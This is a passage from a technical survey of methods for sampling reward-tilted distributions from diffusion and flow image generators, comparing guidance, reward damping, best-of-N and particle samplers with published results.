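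Moitra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional base distribution with two equal clusters, centered at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL target with β = 1 reweights the clusters, while the transport solution with κ = 0.15 is T(y) = 1 + y/2, which moves every point halfway toward 2.

| | Share of left cluster | Center of left cluster | Average reward |
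|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | −2 | −1.27 |
| KL target | 11% | −1.49 | −0.26 |
| Transport target | 50% | 0 | −0.32 |

The average rewards are similar, but the transport target places half its samples around 0, where the base density is about a thirtieth of its peak. For images, a sample there could be an implausible blend of two compositions. The kind of closeness that is easier to compute may not be the kind users want.

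*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a transport-based target to text-to-image generation. It penalizes the squared size of the velocity added to the pretrained flow, summed along the path from starting noise to image. Each starting noise should then lead to the image with the best balance of reward and penalty. Because the flow is deterministic, the value of a noisy image is the reward of one endpoint minus the remaining penalty, with no need to average over completions. The method trains a flow map, a network that jumps between distant noise levels in one call, to follow the gradient of this value.

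They fine-tuned on HPSv2, a learned human-preference score. With 50 network calls per image, the score rose from 0.274 to 0.398, compared with 0.357 for Adjoint Matching and 0.303 for Flow-GRPO. Diversity, the mean squared distance between samples in an image-similarity embedding, fell from 0.281 to 0.217, compared with 0.210 for Adjoint Matching and 0.250 for Flow-GRPO. The new method reached Adjoint Matching's peak reward with 47 times less training compute and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less, not counting the compute needed to obtain the initial flow map. The proof that training ends at the transport optimum does not cover these runs, because they used a simplified reward gradient that worked better in practice.

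### Noising the reward or the features

The linear-tilt formula is exact for a perfect score, but a trained network is accurate only near the noisy images it saw in training. The shift (σ_t²/a_t)v is largest at high noise, where it can take the input far outside that region. Gu, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* that a small average error can guarantee little when the sampler has only the score of the clean distribution. They construct one approximate score that is accurate on average for two widely separated Gaussians, so no algorithm can tell from it which one to sample. Ordinary diffusion sampling avoids this problem by using scores at all noise levels, but how errors affect tilted sampling remains open.

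Two late-2026 methods change the training so that useful rewards become linear and training covers the shifted inputs. In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) append the reward to each data point as an extra coordinate and add noise to it along with the rest. The reward is linear in this coordinate, however complicated it is as a function of the data, so the sampler only has to shift that coordinate. They also use random rescaling during training, which sometimes makes the reward coordinate much larger than the others, as it will be during tilted sampling.

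The method assumes a two-valued reward, data made of +1s and −1s, and a reward label for every training example. The experiments are small enough to allow exact checks. The target gives equal probability to each of the 288 valid 4×4 Sudoku grids. Among 3,000 valid samples, an exact denoiser produced all 288 grids and passed a uniformity test. The trained network produced 287 but failed the test because it favored some grids. In 9×9 Sudoku, where 5 percent of the training grids were valid, a tilt that should have raised the valid share to 95 percent raised it to 87 percent.

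Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, add noise to a feature vector φ(x), such as an image's CLIP embedding, and condition generation on the noisy features. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the base probability of each image by

exp(c·φ(x) − (γ/2)‖φ(x)‖²),

where the noisy features determine c and their noise level determines γ. Conditioning on suitable noisy features is therefore a reward tilt, and the user can choose the reward and its strength after training. If all feature vectors have the same length, the quadratic term is constant and the reward is linear in the features. A widely used aesthetic predictor has this form.

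Semantic noising needs a generator that accepts noisy features. One option is a diffusion model that generates images and embeddings together and is trained with independent noise levels for each. Another is a two-stage system such as Kandinsky 2.2, which generates an embedding from the prompt and then an image from the embedding. Kandinsky needs no retraining, because the shift applies only to its first stage.

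On ImageNet, a moderate aesthetic tilt matched the score and realism of picking the best of 16 samples, using one-sixteenth of the GPU time. Up to that strength, the average score and realism also matched an estimate of the exact tilt made by reweighting ordinary samples. Stronger tilts raised the score further but made images less realistic.

Other rewards must be approximated by a linear-quadratic function of the features. If the true and approximate rewards are jointly normal under the base, the KL divergence between the approximate tilted distribution and the target is (1 − R²) times that between the base and the target, where R² is the share of reward variance that the approximation explains. With a reward standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.25, the base is 8 nats from the target, so tilting by an approximation with R² = 0.8 still leaves 1.6 nats.

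Neither method contradicts the hardness theorem, which assumes that the sampler has access only to the base model's ordinary scores. In the PARTITION example, a perfect denoiser for sign vectors with the reward attached would already contain the solution. The difficulty moves into training, where the network has to learn how the reward or features relate to the data.

### What hardness implies for real images

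The quadratics in the MAX-CUT reduction do not need enormous coefficients, and neural rewards can approximate them. Therefore, unless NP is contained in BPP, no sampler can be both accurate and efficient for every base and every neural reward. Sampling can be hard even when the base is easy to learn. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) considers posterior sampling, which reconstructs data from a noisy measurement and amounts to a negative quadratic tilt. The paper constructs a distribution that is easy to sample without a tilt and has scores that fit in a small neural network. Posterior sampling from it would require inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, by assumption, hard to reverse.

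These are worst-case results, so they do not show that sampling is hard for an aesthetic reward on photographs. In the PARTITION example, the high-reward outcomes can be exponentially rare under the base model, and the target puts nearly all its probability on them. Milder tilts are easy to sample from with any base model. If the difference between the highest and lowest rewards is 5β, rejection sampling keeps at least one image in about 150 on average, at any resolution and for any reward function. The number of base images needed for each one kept rises quickly as β falls, but developers can estimate it for a given prompt by scoring a batch of base images.

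Structure can also make strong tilts tractable. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (2024) gives evidence that posterior sampling is hard in general, but proves that it is efficient under certain conditions. One is a sufficiently precise measurement, which pushes the target toward a single peak. Nobody has shown that human-preference rewards on real images meet such conditions. The efficient samplers above do not cover these rewards either, because they are deep networks that generally aren't convex and don't depend on only a few linear features of the image.

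## Does guidance sample from the tilted distribution?

Few of the rewards developers use on real images fall into the tractable cases, so practical samplers approximate the gradient of V_t. Guidance is the simplest of these samplers. At each step it adds an approximate gradient to the direction supplied by the pretrained network, and one run gives one image. In general, the resulting images do not follow the tilted distribution. For some simple base distributions, the error has an exact formula.

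### Reward-gradient guidance

Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, describe the standard procedure. The sampler computes the plug-in estimate r(E[x_0 | x_t]) and backpropagates through the reward model and the denoising network to get its gradient with respect to x_t. It then takes its usual random step and adds a multiple of the gradient:

x_s = μ(x_t) + η_t ∇r(E[x_0 | x_t]) + τ_t ε.

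Here s is the next noise level, μ(x_t) is the mean of the unguided step, τ_t ε is its fresh noise, and η_t is the guidance strength.

With the exact value function, β would determine the guidance strength η_t. The plug-in estimate is only approximate, so *GLASS Flows* (2025) recommends tuning η_t instead, as earlier guidance methods did. Once developers choose η_t by looking at the results, β no longer identifies the distribution they are sampling.

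### Guidance toward the prompt

The best-known forms of guidance use the prompt itself as the reward. Let c be the prompt and, for this case only, let p(x) be the distribution of images without any prompt. The intended target is

p(x) p(c | x)^(1+w), which is proportional to p(x | c) p(c | x)^w.

If the base is the prompted generator p(x | c), this is a reward tilt with β = 1 and reward w log p(c | x). At w = 0 the base is unchanged, and a larger w favors images that clearly match the prompt.

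Classifier guidance trains a classifier on noisy images and adds 1 + w times the gradient of log p_t(c | x_t) to the unprompted score. Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier, because by Bayes' rule the same gradient is the difference between the network's scores with and without the prompt. The guided score is

∇ log p_t(x_t | c) + w [∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)].

This sum is exactly the score of the target on clean images, but not on noisy ones. The probability p_t(c | x_t) is the average of p(c | x_0) over the clean images that x_t could become, so the guided score follows the gradient of (1 + w) log E[p(c | x_0) | x_t]. The exact value function is log E[p(c | x_0)^(1+w) | x_t], which averages the powers instead of raising the average to a power. The two agree when w = 0, or when x_t already determines how well the final image will match c. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram,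 Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) notes that adding noise and tilting do not commute.

Suppose every clean image matches the prompt with probability 0 or 1, and x_t has probability q of becoming a match. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the exact value is log q for every w. Guidance uses (1 + w) log q instead, so its gradient is 1 + w times as strong as it should be. The guided samples therefore depend on w even though the target does not.

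Earlier papers had noted informally that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, but many others still presented it as doing so. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, for two classes on separate intervals, a deterministic sampler with large w ends near the edge of the requested class's interval farthest from the other class. All points in the interval match the class equally well, so the reward does not favor the edge.

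They also analyzed two overlapping normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and unit variance. With guidance toward the right one, the probability that a sample lies beyond √w approaches 1 as w grows. The exact tilted distribution moves right much more slowly. At w = 100, its density peaks near 2.5, while √w is 10.

The same work offers an explanation for why strong guidance distorts images. In the case of separate intervals, the sampler's path swings past the edge of the data before it returns. Few training examples lie there, and a small error in the network's score estimate can keep the path from returning. For any nonzero level of average score error, Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example in which a large enough w sends nearly every sample outside the data. Their rule of thumb is to use the largest w for which the path does not swing out and return. Also in 2024, Bradley and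 Nakkiran interpreted classifier-free guidance differently, as alternating between ordinary denoising steps and Langevin corrections.

This also affects reward tilting, because text-to-image generators usually run with classifier-free guidance. The base distribution being tilted is therefore the output distribution of a guided sampler. The guided score does not equal the score of the noised base distribution, so every formula that assumes an exact base score holds only approximately.

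### Overshooting the peak

Reward-gradient guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, even with an exact score and a very simple reward. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) solves one such case in closed form, where the base is normal with variance s² and the reward is r(x) = −(x − b)², which peaks at b. At each step, guidance draws one completion from the posterior p(x_0 | x_t) and follows the average gradient of its reward.

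Given x_t, the clean value is normal with some mean m(x_t) and variance v_t. A Gaussian integral gives the exact value function:

V_t(x_t) = −(m(x_t) − b)² / (1 + 2v_t/β) + a term that does not depend on x_t.

The one-sample gradient is, on average, the gradient of −(m(x_t) − b)², without the denominator. The standard procedure, which scores the predicted clean image, gives the same gradient in this case. Both therefore make guidance too strong by a factor of 1 + 2v_t/β. When s² = β, this factor falls from 3 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. While v_t is large, a noisy image whose predicted clean image is far from the peak can still end up close to it, so moving it early helps less than the plug-in estimate implies.

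With u = s²/β, the exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2u/(1 + 2u) of the way to the peak and keeps a fraction 1/(1 + 2u) of the variance. Guidance keeps only a fraction e^(−2u) of the variance and moves the mean a fraction √(πu) e^(−u) erfi(√u) of the way to the peak, where erfi is the imaginary error function.

| Base variance divided by β | Mean moves toward the peak, exact | Mean moves, guided | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, guided |
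|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 121% | 11% | 0.03% |

The overshoot begins at a ratio of about 0.85. An exact tilt never moves the mean past the peak, so the guided distribution in the second and third rows does not match the target at any temperature.

When s = β = 1 and the reward peaks two standard deviations from the base mean, the average reward is −5 under the base, −0.78 under the exact tilt and −0.16 under guidance. Guidance gets a higher reward than the exact tilt but scores worse on the objective J, which penalizes departure from the base (−3.04 against −1.88). Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. The reward here is a parabola, and the whole error comes from the estimate of V_t, not from a flawed or overly complex reward model, which is the usual explanation for reward hacking.

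The proof assumes the memoryless noise schedule, which needs unlimited noise at the start and is numerically unstable there. Practical samplers use less noise, which causes an error in the opposite direction, so samples move too little toward the peak and vary too much. The two errors partly offset each other. Replacing the random completion with the endpoint of a deterministic run does not help. Flow map reward guidance (Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this, and at s = β = 1 it moves the mean 96 percent of the way but keeps only 0.2 percent of the variance.

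### Why more completions help so little

Averaging over k completions at each step improves the estimate, but only slowly as k grows. The reward-weighted average can shift no further than the most extreme of the k completions, and the largest of k standard normal numbers is at most about √(2 log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to prove that guidance with k completions ends within a constant times √(log k) of where guidance with one completion ends. Increasing k from 10 to 1,000 raises that limit by a factor of only 1.7.

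The error that needs correcting grows in proportion to the distance between m(x_t) and the peak, so it has no such limit. When m(x_t) is far from the peak, guidance with many completions therefore behaves almost like guidance with one.

### Choosing between distant modes

Guidance can also fail by having no effect. Suppose the base has two equal, well-separated clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The tilted distribution puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)) in the right-hand cluster, which approaches 1 as R grows. But the reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the step. A completion almost never lands exactly there, so the guidance is zero for every finite k, and samples land in the right-hand cluster half the time, as they would without a reward.

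A step reward is the extreme case, but smooth rewards cause a milder form of the problem. The exact gradient of V_t includes a pull toward every cluster, and the pull toward a distant cluster can dominate if its reward is high enough. A single completion usually lands in the cluster that x_t is already heading for, so its gradient reflects only the reward's slope within that cluster. In an experiment with a smooth reward bump over one cluster, guidance did favor that cluster, and choosing the best of several runs favored it further.

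The defect comes from differentiating the reward, not from sampling completions. The other estimator of ∇V_t, the reward-weighted average of several completions, uses no reward gradients, so it can reflect a step in the reward if some completions land on the far side of it.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem by running guidance n times independently and returning the image with the highest reward. In the two-cluster example, it fails only if all n runs end on the left, so it returns an image from the right-hand cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Dandapanthula and Boffi tested this with clusters at −5 and 5, a step of height 1 and β = 0.2. The tilted distribution puts 99.3 percent of its mass on the right. A single guided run ended there 50.2 percent of the time, and the best of eight runs was there 99.6 percent of the time.

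Choosing the best of several runs can put more probability on the right than the tilt does. If R = β, the tilt puts 73 percent there, while the best of two runs puts 75 percent and the best of four puts 94 percent. The two methods agree only when 2^n = 1 + exp(R/β). A real generator has many clusters with different rewards, so no single n can match the tilt for all of them. Weighted random selection among independent base images avoids this problem as n grows.

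### Reward damping

The Gaussian case suggests a correction for the overshoot. If plug-in guidance is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2v_t/β, the sampler can divide by that factor, which amounts to raising the temperature from β to

β_t = β + 2v_t, with v_t = s²σ_t²/(σ_t² + a_t² s²).

This reward damping weakens guidance most at high noise, restores it to full strength at the end of sampling, and needs no extra computation. When the base distribution is normal with equal variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic, it produces the tilted distribution exactly. When the reward had two peaks, it removed only part of the excess concentration. Images have no single variance s², so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat s as a setting to tune.

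The experiment combined damping with best-of-n on a two-dimensional checkerboard. The base distribution is uniform over 18 squares, the reward is a smooth bump with a maximum of 1, and β is 0.1. Rejection sampling provides exact samples from the tilted distribution for comparison. The spread is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

| Method | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
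| Guidance, one completion | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, eight completions | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of two guided runs | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of four guided runs | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of four guided runs, damped | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plain guidance produces samples with too little reward and too much spread here, because it rarely moves a sample in from a distant square. Taking the best of four runs overcorrects, and damping brings the result back close to the target. Matching the target's reward and spread does not prove that the distributions match. The best of two undamped runs also comes close, and a user without the first row would struggle to choose n and s.

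### Damping on a text-to-image model

For FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, the exact tilted distribution is unknown, and the comparisons are mostly visual. One reward favored images that were bright inside a circle and dark outside it. Plain guidance increased this reward by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, plain guidance made flat blue images without the requested artist and candles, and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept the artist, the candlelight and the orange fur. With ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, plain guidance left the brush out of a scene of an archaeologist brushing talismans. Damped guidance with one completion matched or outperformed guidance with eight, and took 11 to 23 seconds per image instead of 37 to 76.

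Each of these comparisons used four images per setting, and the damping strength varied by prompt. The sampler applied guidance at only five steps and rescaled each gradient to unit length, so the nominal temperature does not correspond to the β of an exact tilt. The experiments show less damage to the prompt's content at high reward, but they do not establish how close the samples are to p*.

In the one test that produced numbers, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Over 20 images per method, the average probability of a yes was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with plain guidance and 0.83 with damping. Plain guidance thus lowered the reward it was supposed to raise, while damping's advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error. Taking the best of 16 images raised every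 method, even the unguided one, to 0.90 or 0.91, so on this prompt the choice of starting noise mattered more than the gradient.

### Best-of-N Guidance

Selection can also take place during sampling. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, carry N partly denoised images at once. At chosen steps, the method predicts a clean image from each particle, scores the N predictions and picks the best. It then gives every particle i the guidance

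(best predicted image − predicted image of particle i) / σ_t².

This has the same form as the exact gradient of V_t, but with the best particle's prediction in place of the reward-weighted average E*. The best particle receives no guidance. The method requires no backpropagation or completions because it reuses predictions that the sampler already computes.

Kim and colleagues prove that their guidance term is the limit, as β goes to zero, of an estimate of ∇V_t/β that weights N candidate images. The theorem covers the guidance at one step, not the distribution of the finished images. E* averages only over images that x_t could become, and at any positive β the weights include each candidate's probability given x_t. At β = 0 the reward outweighs that probability, so a particle heading for one composition is pulled toward another that it would almost never have reached. The method therefore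 aims at higher reward, and the user controls its strength through the number of guided steps and a scale factor, neither of which corresponds to a known β. A version with a positive temperature exists, but it too uses predicted images in place of posterior samples.

Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 using ImageReward as the reward and averaged the scores of four images per GenEval prompt. They did not use GenEval's check for the requested objects in the steering.

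| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Universal Guidance (reward gradients) | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| LiDAR (weighted lookahead samples) | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

Universal Guidance raised the reward, but its images followed their prompts less closely than unguided images did, which is consistent with reward hacking. Best-of-N Guidance improved both reward and prompt following and added about one second of run time. Its advantage is smaller on stronger generators. On the larger model SDXL, when only the best image counts, it lost on GenEval to ordinary best-of-N or to a resampling particle method in five of six comparisons. At equal reward, it kept more diversity than the resampling method, which duplicates some particles and deletes others. The choice of which steps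 to guide must be tuned for each generator, because early predictions are too blurred to rank and the layout is already fixed near the end.

### Putting the reward into the noise

Hwang and colleagues attribute the damage from guidance to another cause. Adding a reward gradient to a step is equivalent to adding (η_t/τ_t) ∇r to the step's noise, but the gradient has visible structure, unlike the Gaussian noise used in training. Over repeated steps, guidance can move the image into regions where the network is unreliable.

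Their remedy is to turn the gradient into something that resembles noise. The operation, called whitening, cuts the gradient into tiles and sorts the values within each tile and then across tiles. It clips each sorted value to the range in which a Gaussian sample would almost always fall, and puts the values back in their places. It repeats this for tile averages and in several transformed versions of the vector. Genuine noise passes through almost unchanged. The sampler then replaces the fresh noise ε with

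√ρ_t w_t + √(1 − ρ_t) ε,

where w_t is the whitened gradient and ρ_t, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

Hwang and colleagues start from the KL-regularized objective, but their sampler does not target that objective's solution. It uses the plug-in estimate of V_t, and the whitened gradient is about as long as ordinary noise however large the reward gradient is. Doubling the reward therefore changes little, whereas under the exact tilt it has the same effect as halving β. The sampler keeps the network's mean μ(x_t), but because w_t is a function of x_t, the average step given x_t still shifts by τ_t √ρ_t w_t, and the random part shrinks. For small steps, the exact tilted sampler shifts the mean by τ_t² ∇V_t/β and leaves the variance unchanged.

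The method is very effective at raising reward. On FLUX with 45 animal prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 6.03 to 7.45 with 25 network calls per image, not counting backward passes. The best competing method reached 7.14 with 500 calls. HPSv2 and ImageReward also rose, although the sampler did not use them. The results were more mixed when PickScore was the reward. The method again had the highest PickScore, at 0.222 with 25 calls against 0.220 for the best competitor with 500, but its ImageReward was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for taking the best of 20 unguided images by PickScore. These comparisons measure rewards, not the variety of images across seeds.

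## How many particles does a particle sampler need?

Importance resampling generates n images from the base model without steering, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Unlike guidance, it converges to the tilted distribution as n grows.

Taking the highest-scoring image instead has no fixed target distribution. If rewards are normal with standard deviation s, the best of four images averages 1.0s above the base mean, the best of 16 averages 1.8s, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2s. With importance resampling, the average reward levels off at s²/β above the base mean, however many images the user generates.

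The number of images it needs grows roughly as exp(KL(p*, p)), according to a 2018 theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, apply to diffusion models. For normal rewards the divergence is s²/(2β²), which gives these counts:

| s/β | KL in nats | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
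| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 |

The method begins to work at these particle counts, but accurate sampling needs more particles. At s/β = 3, one in 90 base images scores more than 2.3 standard deviations above the base mean, compared with about three-quarters of images from the tilted distribution.

### Selecting before the images are finished

Importance resampling spends most of its computation on images that end up with almost no weight. Sequential Monte Carlo tries to drop them early. It carries K partly denoised images, called particles, and repeats three operations as it moves from noise level t to a lower level s:

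1. Propose: move each particle with a random denoising step q(x_s | x_t), which may be the base sampler's own step p(x_s | x_t) or a guided one.
2. Weight: give each particle the weight [p(x_s | x_t) / q(x_s | x_t)] exp((V̂_s(x_s) − V̂_t(x_t))/β), where V̂ is an estimate of the soft value function.
3. Resample: draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising particles are copied and poor ones disappear.

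The first factor corrects for guided proposals and equals 1 for the base sampler. The second increases a particle's weight when its estimated value rises. In the earlier example at β = 0.25, a particle with value 1.83 moves with equal probability to an image with value 1.99, which gives it a weight of 1.9, or to one with value 1.25, which gives it a weight of 0.1.

V̂ is usually the plug-in estimate, which can be badly wrong at high noise. The method still converges to p* as K grows, because the errors cancel. Suppose the proposals come from the base and each particle starts with weight exp(V̂_T/β). In the product of the weights along one path, every intermediate estimate appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only exp(r(x_0)/β) remains if the last step uses the actual reward. For example, at β = 1, a particle with estimated values of 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9 and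 a final reward of 1.0 has log-weights of 0.4, 1.1, −0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.0.

Errors in V̂ cancel on average under resampling, because an overrated particle gets too many copies but each copy later gets a lower weight. With few particles, however, those copies may displace all the better particles, and later weights cannot bring them back. Errors in V̂ therefore raise the number of particles the sampler needs without changing the distribution it converges to.

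One particle is enough if the sampler uses the exact V_t and proposes from the tilted transitions. All weights are then equal, so resampling is unnecessary.

### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

Wu and colleagues' Twisted Diffusion Sampler uses plug-in guidance for both the proposals and the weights. With one particle, it is ordinary reward-gradient guidance, and additional particles correct the bias. Their convergence proof requires regularity conditions on the proposals and weights, but not accurate value estimates.

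In two-dimensional tests with known answers, the squared error of the estimated mean fell in inverse proportion to the number of particles. The error of plain guidance stayed large however many samples Wu and colleagues drew. They also steered an unconditional model of handwritten digits toward a chosen digit. With 64 particles, nearly every image passed the classifier used for steering, whereas with plain guidance most images meant to show a 7 did not resemble one. Skipping the intermediate resampling and instead weighting only the finished images worked about as well with the same number of particles, so on this task the gain came mostly from the guided proposals and the final weights.

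Computing time grows linearly with the number of particles, K, and every particle needs backpropagation through the denoiser. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used 16 particles and judged the samples by eye.

### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, drop the guidance. Their Feynman–Kac steering can propose from the base sampler, so the reward may be a black box, and it resamples at only a few steps. In the text-to-image experiments, the sampler took 100 denoising steps and resampled every 20, with ImageReward as the reward and β = 0.1. These are the scores of the highest-reward image in each batch:

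| Generator | Method | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 0.187 | 0.448 |
| | Best of four | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| | Steering, four particles | 0.898 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One image | 0.372 | 0.510 |
| | Best of four | 0.888 | 0.617 |
| | Steering, four particles | 1.006 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.871 | 0.557 |
| | Best of four | 1.236 | 0.635 |
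| | Steering, four particles | 1.298 | 0.649 |

Most of the improvement over a single image comes from choosing among four. Steering adds a smaller improvement and takes little extra time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering four particles took 8.1 seconds, compared with 7.3 for generating four independent images. Adding reward gradients to the proposals raised ImageReward to 1.290 but took 55 seconds.

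Singhal and colleagues made two choices in these experiments that favor reward over exactness. They reported the best particle instead of one drawn by weight, which is the same maximization that leaves best-of-n without a fixed target. They also used a "max potential", which weights each particle by exp(m/β), where m is the highest estimated reward on its path so far. They did this because ImageReward has a ceiling of about 2, and a particle that reaches it early gains nothing more from a weight based on increases in reward.

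Max potentials do not cancel along a path, so to recover p*, the sampler has to divide the final weight exp(r(x_0)/β) by the product of all the earlier weights. Singhal and colleagues include this correction in their general definition, but their description of the text-to-image experiments gives only the max formula. If the reward estimates were accurate from the start and the sampler weighted particles five times without the correction, each path would have weight exp(5r/β), which is equivalent to sampling at one-fifth of the intended temperature.

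### What copying does to variety

Every resampling round can leave several particles with the same ancestor. Even when all K weights are equal, two particles drawn independently with replacement have the same parent with probability 1/K. After four rounds with K = 4, the chance that two particles still descend from different starting noises is (3/4)⁴, or 32 percent. With K = 16, it is 77 percent. Unequal weights lower both figures. Systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, duplicates no particles when the weights are equal, but still duplicates a particle that holds most of the weight.

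Copies separate again because each receives fresh noise, but those made late in sampling have the same layout. Singhal and colleagues measured variety within a batch of four images as the average squared distance between their CLIP embeddings. With steering at β = 0.1, variety fell from 0.248 for independent images to 0.071 in SDXL, and from 0.318 to 0.087 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

A strong tilt may itself be narrow, so these figures alone do not show how much variety the copying destroyed. A run at β = 1 is more informative, because the exact tilt there should keep most of the base model's variety. ImageReward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, judging by how much the best of four images beats the average, so the tilt is only about an eighth of a nat from the base. The batch's diversity still fell by nearly half, to 0.164, and copying probably accounts for most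 of that loss.

Diversity within a run matters to a user who keeps the whole batch. If the user instead runs the sampler four times with fresh noise and keeps one image per run, the four images are independent, even if the particles within each run share ancestors. Their variety depends on the distribution that a K-particle run produces. Independent runs take K times as much compute per image, and each can still favor the wrong clusters if K is small.

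### Moving particles instead of copying them

Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove the copying in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*. Their method adds a velocity to each particle during sampling. Without it, some particles would gain weight and others would lose it. The velocity is chosen to change the density in the same way as those weights would have. If it were exact, all weights would stay equal.

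No formula gives the exact velocity, so the method approximates it with smooth functions centered on the particles. Finding the best approximation requires solving a system of K linear equations at each step, which adds under 1 percent to the running time. The method ignores the small weights that remain, so its accuracy depends on how closely the fitted velocity approximates the exact one.

The clearest test used a protein generator trained on randomly rotated structures and a reward that depended only on distances within the molecule, so samples from the exact target must have random orientations. Two random orientations differ by 126.5 degrees on average. With 16 particles, Feynman–Kac correctors, a sampler that resamples weighted particles, produced structures whose orientations differed by 0.6 degrees, a loss of variety due entirely to the sampler. The interacting particles differed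 by 122.1 degrees.

Filling in the missing half of cat photographs gave a similar result. The average perceptual distance between the 16 images was 0.004 with the correctors and 0.231 with interacting particles. On average, the images were about equally close to the original under both methods, but the best of the 16 was clearly closer with interacting particles. Kalaivanan and colleagues did not test text-to-image generation. The method needs the reward gradient, and they warn that particles may fail to cross between distant modes when that gradient is weak compared with the base score.

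### Reusing finished images

A particle sampler also discards the information it gathered when a run ends. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this information in a tree whose nodes are noisy images and whose branches are denoising steps. The algorithm starts at the root and repeatedly picks a child with probability proportional to exp(V̂/β), where V̂ is the child's estimated value, until it reaches a node with room for another child. It adds a child there, denoises it to a finished image and scores that image. It then updates the values of the new node's ancestors with the soft Bellman equation, replacing the average over all possible next steps with an average over the children in the tree.

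The values come from the rewards of finished images, so the plug-in error disappears. For bounded rewards, the samples converge to p* as the number of completed images grows. Once the tree is built, drawing from it needs no network calls, but drawing many more images than it contains will produce repeats.

Jain and colleagues steered an unconditional CIFAR-10 model toward each of ten classes and compared 5,000 samples per class with real images. They measured the mismatch between the two sets by Fréchet distance (FID) and diversity by the average distance between CLIP embeddings. All methods used a million network calls.

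| Method | FID (lower is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | 0.542 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with guidance and tempering | 0.241 | 0.530 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.313 | 0.487 |
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | 0.487 | 0.469 |

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler had higher average rewards than the tree but lower diversity, which Jain and colleagues interpreted as a sign of mode collapse. When the target was any even digit, the sampler drew too many twos and too few fours. Although it is exact in the limit of infinitely many particles, its samples evidently did not match the target well even at this budget.

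For text-to-image generation, Jain and colleagues used a search variant that always follows the child with the highest value and so does not sample from p*. It matched the reward of best-of-n with up to five times less computation. With an aesthetic reward that does not depend on the prompt, ordinary particle steering scored higher than the search, but its images were visibly over-optimized.

### Bounds on the error

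A guarantee for a finite budget would be more useful than one for infinitely many particles. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, prove one that covers part of the problem. Their target can give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. Without that extra weight it is the ordinary tilt, and their bound on the total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability of any event, becomes

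exp(R/β) √T ε / (2β).

R is the range of the reward, T is the number of denoising steps, and ε is the error of the value estimates, averaged over noisy images from the base.

With R = 4, as for ImageReward, and 100 steps at β = 1, the bound is about 270ε, so keeping it below 0.1 requires value estimates accurate to within 0.0004. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10¹⁷, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The factor is large because value estimates that are accurate on typical images from the base model may be poor on the rare images that a strong tilt favors.

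The bound also assumes that the sampler draws exactly from each tilted transition, which a finite set of particles can only approximate. Liang and Yu leave the number of particles to future work, so their result does not establish whether four or 4,000 are enough.

### Four to 16 particles in practice

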